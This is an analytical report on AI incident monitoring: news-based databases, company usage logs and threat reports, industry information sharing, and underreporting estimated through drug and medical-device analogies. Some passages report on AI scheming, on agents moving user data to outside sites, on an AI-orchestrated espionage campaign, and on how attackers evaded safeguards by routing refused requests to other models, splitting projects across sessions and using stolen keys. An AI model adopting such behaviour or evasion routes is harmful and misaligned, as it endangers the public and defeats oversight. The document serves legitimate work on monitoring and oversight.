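Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a harm must pass before it reaches a news-based monitor: someone must detect it, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and then the report must be picked up by the database and judged to be in scope. Disadvantages at each filter multiply. If a case from a poorly covered country is half as likely as an American one to pass each of three filters, it is an eighth as likely to appear.

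They contrast a US chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral, which a news-based monitor will almost certainly record, with a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The credit-scoring system may do more damage, but it has no single dramatic victim and perhaps no journalist investigating it.

Large companies also attract more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any other company in its sample except Alphabet. The total alone doesn't show whether that is because OpenAI has so many users, because journalists watch it closely, or because its products cause more harm.

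Editors can correct some of this by searching neglected places more thoroughly. The AI Incident Database added 109 records between February and April 2026, partly because an editor searched news from the Balkans and elsewhere in Southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. Some of the events were older. The increase in records from the region reflects the editor's search, but a researcher could mistake it for a sudden outbreak of incidents.

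Slow harms are harder to correct for because they may never produce a news story. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from three public collections. It warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event, so the collections probably undercount it. The collections also contain no accounts from the children themselves.

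For dangerous capabilities, the most serious bias may be against technical events. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that journalists are unlikely to cover niche incidents in which nobody dies, and that a report can take days to months to enter a database. It proposes searching open sources directly for cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals of its own. The monitors can be much faster when the press is interested. In the Hugging Face case, the first OECD entry came four days after the company's announcement, but journalists had little chance to notice the earlier near misses.

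### Duplicates and disagreements

Mengesha and colleagues tested both monitors by trying to measure how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In the OECD monitor, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, far too few to establish a trend.

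The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve were individual cases, three were safety tests of chatbots and three were general stories. Two of the general stories raised the estimated number of harmful conversations from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Human editors had removed most of the duplicates, but a total could still depend almost entirely on how an analyst treated those two stories.

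People and language models also classify incidents differently. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) had three people tag the same five incidents. Their tags overlapped by 0.71 on average, where 1 means identical, while ChatGPT's overlapped with theirs by about 0.55. The people disagreed most about the type of harm, which is one of the OECD framework's mandatory fields. A test of five incidents with a 2024 chatbot is weak evidence about today's models, but it is more relevant to the OECD monitor, which still uses models from that period.

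News stories seem harder to classify than security reports. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into categories of security weakness. It treats its results for the 342 incidents written in the style of news summaries as less reliable than the rest.

Even if everyone agreed on an incident's label, that would not establish its cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minorities. The AI Incident Database attributed this to "distributional bias", meaning roughly that the training data were skewed. With the developer's records, an investigator might have learned something more useful, such as whether the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training had received poor instructions.

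### Coverage, use or harm?

TIME reported that the AI Incident Database's annual incident count rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed 2024's by October. It attributed the rise partly to increased media coverage.

The number of incidents a monitor records depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely each harm is to reach the monitor. Suppose use doubles, harm per use falls by a quarter, and journalists become twice as likely to report each case. The monitor's count triples, even though actual harm rises by only half and the average use has become safer.

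Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while the number of these conversations with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. On those figures, the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%, so chatbots became safer per conversation but did more harm overall.

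The estimated totals may be much too high, though, because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and OpenAI had measured harmful responses on deliberately difficult conversations. Their model gave a probability of only 59% that use was growing while harm per use fell, and a 32% probability that the data could not support any classification.

The number of reported incidents could also fall while harm grows. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses the AI Incident Database in an index for insurers, points out that journalists may lose interest as AI becomes routine. It suggests that this probably already outweighs the extra attention AI receives. Dividing the number of incidents by the volume of AI news does not solve the problem. The OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, but a surge in stories about AI investment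 would lower that share even if AI were no safer.

### What the monitors do well

The two AI monitors do much the same job as the EU drugs agency's scanning of news and social media. The main difference is that the agency can ask national focal points to confirm a story, while the monitors publish their entries with no comparable office to consult.

Neither monitor offers anything like a laboratory notification, because nobody could use an entry to recognise the same AI model in another attack.

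The missing check would be fairly easy to add. The EU's AI Office could routinely follow up on new entries that involve the most capable models, asking the developer which version was responsible and whether its tests had predicted the behaviour. The office was in contact with OpenAI about the RubyGems attack without a formal report.

The monitors are very useful as a source of leads for such questions. They include countries and products that no reporting law covers, and a company cannot keep an incident out of them by staying silent once a journalist has the story. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how press attention shifts among them. That could help an official notice that a subject is getting more coverage and decide to look into it.

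Human editors can also connect events that companies disclose separately. The AI Incident Database links the Hugging Face record to one from September, in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites in 53 instances. An assessor checking whether agents keep moving data to places they shouldn't can start with those two records and their attached reports.

After someone removes the duplicates and checks the cases, the monitors can also give a minimum number of incidents. Three confirmed cases of self-harm are enough to disprove a company's claim that it has never happened, though they can't show how common the problem is.

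## What AI companies' usage logs show

A company that runs a model on its own servers can examine what users asked and what the model answered, because every request passes through those servers. It can find harmful conversations without waiting for a journalist to find them. It also knows how many other conversations took place, which nobody can work out from news stories. No drug agency has a similar record of drug use. EUDA can study seized powder, hospital patients and waste water, but it never observes people taking drugs.

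The findings companies publish from these records are mainly threat reports about users they have banned and statistics on how common a sensitive kind of use is. Both depend on how the company selects a few conversations from an enormous number.

### How companies choose conversations to review

Classifiers do most of the screening. These programs score text for signs of a particular kind of harm. Anthropic runs them on what users type and on the replies of its model, Claude. A high score can block a reply or prompt an investigation.

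A classifier finds only the kinds of harm it was built to find. Anthropic developed the system described in *Clio* (2024) to notice unexpected uses. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarises each cluster. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from such summaries, Clio also discards clusters with few chats or users (fewer than 50 chats, for example). Another model then grades the summaries for privacy.

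Discarding small clusters protects users, but it weakens early warning. If only 12 people were asking how to modify the same virus, their conversations might never appear in the summaries. Clio is therefore best at revealing fairly common uses that nobody predicted, and a company needs a targeted classifier or a tip to find rarer ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

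### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These would be the results for a million conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

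Only about 0.9% of the flagged conversations (90 of 10,089) are harmful. The classifier is fairly accurate, but harmless conversations are so numerous that a 1% error rate produces over a hundred false alarms for every harmful conversation flagged.

A company that banned every flagged user would mostly ban innocent people, so it needs a further check. If a second classifier were just as accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would leave 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones flagged, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because both classifiers might misjudge the same things, such as a novelist's murder scene.

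Estimating how common the harm is requires even more precision. The classifier flags about 1% of all conversations, a hundred times the true share of harmful ones. An analyst can subtract the expected false alarms, but a tiny error in the assumed false-alarm rate makes the estimate badly wrong. If the analyst assumes a rate of 1%, the estimate will be more than three times too high when the real rate is 1.02%, and below zero when it is 0.98%.

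### OpenAI's figures on suicide and psychosis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of distress are among ChatGPT's users. The company defined the warning signs in detailed guides, which outside mental health experts reviewed, and then estimated how often those signs appeared in real conversations. The last column below multiplies OpenAI's percentages by the 800 million weekly users reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

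| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. About one in 10,000 messages suggests psychosis or mania, the same rate as harmful conversations in the worked example. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty and compares it to testing for a rare disease, but its announcement does not give its detection and false-alarm rates. It calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially. The true numbers could be considerably higher or lower, though they are unlikely to be small in absolute terms.

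The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Someone who mentions suicide to a chatbot may have been in distress long before, and may get useful help from it. To estimate the harm, a regulator would need to know how often ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in real self-harm conversations by an estimated 65%, but it did not report the rate before or after. A 65% cut could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad replies as the second.

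OpenAI did publish absolute scores from one test, in which the new model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The test was deliberately hard, so its error rates do not represent ordinary use. The standard for a good reply is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

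These statistics would be more useful for early warning if OpenAI updated them regularly. However, OpenAI expects its definitions and methods to change and says later figures may not be comparable. If it ran the old and new methods side by side for a few months, a regulator could tell a real increase from a change in measurement.

### Threat reports on banned accounts

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks misusing its models by October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic and Google publish similar reports. These reports typically explain who seems to have been behind the accounts, what they asked the model to do, and what resulted.

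It is hard to establish from usage logs how much harm misuse has caused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that appeared to involve hundreds of targets at a time and bring in thousands of dollars a day. Those figures came from what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify them.

Investigators can sometimes check a user's claims outside the usage logs. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI needed evidence from outside the logs to judge the campaign's effect. It searched social media and found matching posts, most of which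 had attracted almost no attention.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest published set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each user's actions to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage.

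The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues believe that attackers are using AI for riskier work, but accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their selection of accounts could also matter, because they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and people who use a model throughout an attack probably leave more detail than people who ask it for one script. The rise is worth investigating, but it doesn't show how much more dangerous Anthropic's users as a whole have become.

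It is hard to infer the number of users from the number of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller that used one account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. It also attributes 5,380 fraudulent accounts to a network used by a single company, the Chinese AI developer Moonshot.

### Which reports revealed something new

A threat report can show real-world use of a capability that experts had seen only in tests or not at all. The clearest example is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools and let it do most of the work. Guru and colleagues later described how Claude scanned networks, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected passwords and keys, and used them to move further into a victim's systems. People set the strategy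 and directed the final download of stolen data.

This attacker received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. The new element was an AI agent that chained the techniques together and decided what to try next. The standard catalogue has no entry for this, so an analyst who only counted techniques would have missed the attack's most important feature.

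One month earlier, OpenAI had reported that attackers were using its models to speed up familiar methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities. Both companies could have been right, because each was describing its own users. A reassuring report from one provider is therefore weak evidence about AI misuse in general.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed a criminal had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google inferred AI's involvement from the code rather than from its usage logs. The code had textbook formatting, unusually helpful explanations and an invented severity score. Google does not think the criminal used its model, Gemini, but as with the RubyGems packages, the code did not show which model had written it.

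Outsiders can also notice misuse before the provider reports it. The security company ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, malicious Android software that sends descriptions of the phone's screen to Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap. Gemini had been processing these requests, but a record of misuse doesn't help much until someone recognises what it shows. After ESET identified the software, Google found further capabilities in it and disabled the attacker's assets.

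The main change in the cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report was that lone criminals and activists were now using methods Anthropic had associated with a suspected state-sponsored group in 2025. The Next Web summarised these cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", which is mostly fair. Some of the cases outside hacking were new to public reporting. In Yemen, a group used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Governments and UN investigators have traditionally reconstructed such programmes from recovered hardware, often after somebody has used the weapon.

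Anthropic also described five biology cases, and believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons. In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. In another, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block this because the work focused on weakening the virus and had legitimate uses.

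These cases are good evidence that scientists use AI for research that could be dangerous, but much weaker evidence that AI has made a biological weapon easier to build. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries, along with some technical details, so outsiders cannot check its judgement.

### Who learned first

In most of these cases, the company knew first and decided whom to tell. Anthropic told government authorities and other AI companies about the chikungunya case when it finished its investigation in May 2026. The public learned of it about four months later, on 10 September. Google worked with the maker of the vulnerable software on the zero-day exploit and may have prevented an attack. For many other cases, Anthropic says only that it shared information with authorities "where appropriate", so it is unclear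 which authorities learned what, or when.

When a company chooses whom to warn, it can leave out the regulator that would decide on a restriction, though there are good reasons to first warn the people who can stop an attack. The biology cases caused no known injury, so they would probably not count as serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic could have kept them private. It deserves credit for publishing them, but it chose the cases it considered most notable and novel, so they are not a representative sample.

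### What the logs leave out

The largest gap in usage logs is the use of open-weight models, whose weights are published. When people run one on their own computers, its developer receives no requests and has no log to search. The Chinese user who asked ChatGPT about the Takaichi campaign claimed that government teams were using locally installed models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this claim, and learned of it only because the user also used ChatGPT.

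A provider's records of its own service can also be incomplete. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider does not keep their conversations. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. A classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but investigators cannot read the conversation later. The platform in the chikungunya case, which served dozens of life scientists, used a service with zero data retention to hide what the scientists were asking. Anthropic could see more of the operation because the platform's developers also used Claude through other accounts.

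When someone uses a stolen access key, the activity is still logged, but under the wrong person. One activist hacked European political organisations for a month using only keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacks would have looked like the customer's own activity to anyone who checked which customer a key belonged to.

Attackers can also divide a project so that no one sees all of it. The Yemeni group spread its work over many sessions to hide its purpose. Others use several companies' models. The developers of the chikungunya platform changed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude's logs might then contain only the harmless part of a project, and a fall in blocked requests could mean that users had switched to other models rather than given up.

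Blocking misuse on a hosted model can reduce what its provider learns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls it ironic that Chinese operators used American AI to criticise American AI. OpenAI could describe their work in detail because they used a hosted model. If they had installed an open model instead, OpenAI could have studied their social media posts but not the instructions behind them.

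### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can fill some of these gaps by comparing what they see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, runs a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed it in March 2025. They may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or detect a known attacker, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

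According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. These should help companies block attacks that have already worked on a competitor's model. None of the examples is a report of a newly discovered capability, which is what an early warning system would need most.

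FDD (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also agreed in April 2026 to use the Forum to share information about Chinese efforts to copy their models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies have a commercial reason to cooperate on this, but less reason to tell competitors that their own new model has an alarming ability, particularly before its release.

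The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments. It argues that companies should normally share near misses and other early signs voluntarily, and that they will share less if sharing creates a legal duty to report. This concern is reasonable for the daily exchange of jailbreaks, but less convincing for a capability that could cause mass harm, because the companies that receive the warning can improve their own safeguards but cannot restrict a competitor's model. Drug notifications go to governments, which can ban the substance. The Forum could do something similar by sending regulators a short notice, without technical details, whenever a member reports a capability of concern.

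## What goes unreported, and how far it can be measured

Laboratory findings, company reports, news stories and usage logs each capture only some of what happens. Underreporting is the gap between the events that occurred and those that reached the body meant to receive them. Nobody knows how large this gap is for AI incidents in general. Researchers have measured it many times for the side effects of medicines, and it is usually very large.

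### Side effects that nobody reports

Medicines regulators rely heavily on doctors and pharmacists to report suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries. The researchers in these studies had searched intensively for side effects, which made it possible to work out what share never reached an official reporting system. The median share was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

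Serious drug reactions went unreported nearly as often as side effects in general. The median share unreported was 95% in hospitals. In general practice it was 80%, compared with 95% for side effects of all kinds. Across 19 studies, each of one serious reaction to one drug, the median was 85%.

Individual results vary far more than these medians suggest. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes two studies of severe skin reactions. In Canada, only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away, reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. The 91% that Wei and Heim cite for aircraft collisions with wildlife is higher still. This range is too wide to justify applying the 94% figure to AI.

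The reports that do arrive often lack basic details. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that reporters had filled in 30% of the available fields in the American and Canadian databases, 40% in the British one and 51% in the Danish one.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

An intensive search also misses cases, so researchers need a way to estimate how many events no one has recorded. One method comes from ecology. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back, then later catches 50 fish and finds that 10 are marked. The first catch was therefore about a fifth of the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 500.

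Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, did the same with kidney injuries caused by medicines at a university hospital in Amiens, France. For the first half of 2019, they found 445 cases by going through hospital records and 36 in the national side-effect database. Twenty-seven cases were on both lists. The hospital search had therefore found 27 of the 36 reported cases, or 75%. If it had also found 75% of the unreported cases, the total would be:

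445 × 36 ÷ 27 ≈ 593

The estimated total is about 593 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 485 to 702. The two lists together contained 454 cases, so about 139 were on neither. Only 6.1% of the estimated total had reached the national database, even though French law requires health professionals to report side effects.

The method works only if both lists cover the same population and period, the researchers match the cases correctly, and each list catches all kinds of case equally well. The lists must also be independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Independence is doubtful in Amiens, where about 53% of the reported injuries were of the most severe grade, compared with 18% of the unreported ones. Severe cases may also be easier to find in hospital records. If so, the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the true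 total is higher than 593.

If researchers know how much people use a product, they can estimate how much harm goes unreported without matching individual cases. For each of two kinds of eye drops, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared the number of voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number of side effects per 10,000 doses used in a study that actively looked for them. For a chatbot, an analyst could compare complaints per million conversations with the rate of harm in a random sample of conversations that reviewers had read closely.

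### Drug deaths that toxicology misses

A drug's role in a death can go unreported because the laboratory fails to detect the drug. Nitazene opioids are so potent that a fatal dose can leave very little in the blood. *In vitro structure–activity relationships and forensic case series* found that concentrations were generally a few billionths of a gram per millilitre or less, so a laboratory needs a very sensitive test to detect them.

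The laboratory also has to know what to look for. *Post‐Mortem Identification and Toxicological Findings of Fluetonitazepyne and Isotonitazepyne* describes a May 2025 case in which toxicologists testing a dead person's urine at first matched only a marker molecule that they had previously linked to one nitazene. A further search of the data pointed to another, isotonitazepyne, which they later confirmed against a reference standard. A laboratory without the marker on its list might have found nothing.

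Nitazenes can also break down after death. For *Is nitazene-related mortality underestimated?*, Chen, Aldabergenov and colleagues gave nitazenes to 12 anaesthetised rats. They refrigerated the bodies for a week and then kept some of the blood samples in a refrigerator for another month, because British toxicologists typically take about a month to analyse a sample. On average only 14% of the drug remained, according to King's College London's *UK's growing synthetic opioid problem* (2026). Coroners cannot simply scale up old results to compensate, because the rate of breakdown may vary and be difficult to predict, according to *Micro‐QuEChERS Extraction for Broad‐Spectrum LC‐QQQ‐MS Quantification of Nitazene Analogs in Plasma*.

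To look for missed deaths, Chen and colleagues forecast how many people in Birmingham and Solihull would die from other drugs in 2023. They expected 107 deaths, but there were 142, an excess of 33%. King's College London announced that nitazene deaths could be underestimated by up to a third.

That conclusion does not follow from the forecast. The 33% is the 35 extra deaths divided by all the expected deaths from other drugs, not by nitazene deaths. Even if all 35 were missed nitazene deaths, the share missed would depend on how many coroners had already found in the area: a third if they had found 70, half if they had found 35. Some of the extra deaths may also have been unrelated to nitazenes, as the university says only that missed nitazenes could explain "at least some" of them. The forecast is therefore weak evidence of how many nitazene deaths toxicologists miss, although the rat experiment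 is good evidence that they do miss them.

### AI medical devices in the FDA's database

Medical devices are one of the few uses of AI with an official incident register old enough to study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps reports in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, so the database includes near misses as well as harm.

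*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose, account for 594 of the reports. In the paper's breakdown, the four largest product categories make up 82% of the reports, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that fewer than five devices produced over 98%.

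Reports on AI devices omitted more than reports on devices in general:

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% (65% from the paper's own counts) | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

These gaps matter because an AI device may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. An investigator who does not know where the failures happened cannot check for this.

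The number of reports is also a poor guide to how dangerous a device is. Many complaints about the glucose monitor resulted from user error, such as using expired test strips, and its manufacturer may have been diligent about reporting. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but in both it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

A rise in reports is hard to interpret, as shown by a Reuters investigation republished in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, was on the market for about three years before its maker added AI in 2021. In those three years, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the AI was added, the agency has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events. The AI may have made the device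 worse, but surgeons may also have used the device more often or become more willing to report problems. The current owner says the reports show only that the system was in use during the operations. An analyst would need at least the number of operations in each period to test these explanations.

Reuters found 1,401 reports from between 2021 and October 2025 on devices that the FDA lists as using AI. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may be about problems such as a broken cable or a faulty screen. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that the standard naming systems for medical devices have no codes for AI, so its researchers had to screen reports partly by hand.

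In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform to replace MAUDE and several other databases, which together had received about 6 million reports a year. The agency planned to include medical devices by the end of May and to publish reports in real time rather than quarterly. Faster publication should make a cluster of failures visible sooner, but it won't fill in missing dates or show whether the AI was at fault.

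### Crashes of automated vehicles

Road safety has a register with a simpler rule about AI's role. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order requiring manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems, such as robotaxis, or with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) describes it as the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles.

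*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counts 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been on during the 30 seconds before the crash. The analyst needs to know only whether the system was on, not whether it caused the crash, which avoids most of the arguments about blame that complicate reports on medical devices. The count will include some crashes that were entirely another driver's fault, but investigators can examine those afterwards.

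Even this simple rule has led to errors. NHTSA found that companies had reported driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa. NHTSA also warns that when two companies report the same crash, it counts the crash twice if it lacks the information to match the reports.

The agency changed the order in June 2025. The table combines NHTSA's descriptions of the old and new rules with FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

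| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most serious crashes | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
| Several companies know of the same crash | Each must report it | One report is enough |
| A company has no crashes in a month | It must still file a report | No report |
| Minor crashes of automated driving systems | No minimum damage | Damage above $1,000 |

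In practice, the $1,000 rule exempts crashes that cause less than that amount of damage, although FleetOwner lists it as an added requirement. Suppose an operator's cars have 100 minor crashes a month both before and after the change, and 30 of them cause less than $1,000 of damage. If the manufacturer and the operator each reported every crash under the old rules, the agency would have received 200 reports a month. It would now receive 70, one for each remaining crash, although the cars are no safer.

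NHTSA also changed its charts, which used to group crashes by whether the vehicle was equipped with automated driving and now group them by which system was switched on. Anyone comparing an old chart with a new one could therefore mistake the effect of this regrouping for a change in safety.

Removing duplicate and empty reports made sense because they give the agency no new information. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the new version drops some useful reports and does little about companies that fail to report. Researchers could estimate how many crashes go unreported by matching the companies' reports with police records or insurance claims, as Rey and colleagues did with hospital records.

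### How 200 incidents become 12 reports

A regulator receives a report only if an event occurs and is noticed, attributed to AI, judged reportable, and reported. The numbers in this example are invented. Each share is the proportion of events from the row above that remain.

| Step | Share that gets through | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | | 200 |
| Someone notices it | 0.5 | 100 |
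| Someone attributes it to AI | 0.4 | 40 |
| Someone judges it reportable | 0.6 | 24 |
| Someone reports it | 0.5 | 12 |

Only 6% of the 200 events reach the regulator, although at least 40% of the remaining events get through each step. If a strict law made people report every event they judged reportable, the regulator would still receive only 24 reports, because the other 176 events would have dropped out earlier.

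Some evidence suggests that health workers fail to report side effects mainly because they don't recognise them. In a survey described in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 55 of 132 respondents had never reported a side effect. Of those 55, 43 said they would have done so if they had recognised one, though they may have overstated how conscientious they would have been.

The example also shows that reports can double without harm doubling. Suppose news coverage makes people better at recognising AI's role, and the share of events they attribute to it rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The regulator then receives 24 reports, up from 12, from the same 200 events. If the number of events instead doubles to 400 but people notice only a quarter of them, the regulator still receives 12 reports.

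Dividing the number of reports by the estimated reporting rate corrects for underreporting only if the estimate is accurate. In the example, 12 divided by 0.06 gives the right answer of 200 events because the true shares are known. An analyst who guessed each of the four shares 0.1 too high would estimate about 95 events, and one who guessed each 0.1 too low would estimate 500.

An absence of reports is weak evidence of safety when each event has only a 6% chance of being reported. If ten events occur and their chances of being reported are independent, the regulator has a 54% chance of receiving no reports. That chance falls below 5% only when at least 49 events occur. If nobody can notice a certain kind of harm, the regulator will receive no reports of it, however often it occurs.

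*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI medical devices, 43 of which had been recalled. For 22 of the recalled devices, the study found no entry in either the FDA's MAUDE database or a collection of manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Some entries may have been missed because the study searched by product name, or because manufacturers can report certain malfunctions in grouped summaries. A manufacturer may also recall a device before it harms anyone.

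Of the 826 devices with no reports, 2.7% had been recalled, compared with 27% of the 77 devices with at least one. A regulator could therefore reasonably inspect the devices with reports first, but inspecting only those would have missed half of the recalled devices.

### Which AI harms are most likely to go unreported

No one appears to have published an estimate, comparable to those for medicines, of the share of AI incidents that go unreported. The table lists seven kinds of incident that reports probably undercount, and the reasons for thinking so.

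| Kind of incident | Where most cases probably drop out | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm that builds up slowly | Attribution | Partly measured, through estimates of risky conversations rather than injuries |
| Discrimination that victims cannot see | Noticing | Inferred, although an audit can measure it in a particular system |
| Near misses | Judging whether to report | Inferred from a few well-documented cases |
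| Incidents during a company's internal use | Noticing and reporting | Partly measured, through companies' reviews of their own logs |
| Harm from open-weight models | Noticing and attribution | Inferred from the lack of central logs |
| Successful misuse | Noticing | Inferred |
| Harm in countries with little press coverage | Reporting | Inferred from how news-based monitors work |

Slow psychological harm has the most data behind it. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 4 million harmful chatbot conversations in 2025, but found only three individual cases in the OECD monitor. These figures do not give a reporting rate, because most of those conversations may have injured nobody. Some injuries may also be missed because a doctor treating a patient who had become more isolated over a year might not ask about chatbots.

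An individual victim of discrimination may have nothing to report. A rejected job applicant cannot tell whether equally qualified people from another group got interviews. Babic and colleagues describe a similar problem with a diagnostic device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient is healthy, the device may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with it. No report about one patient could reveal this, so somebody has to examine the whole group.

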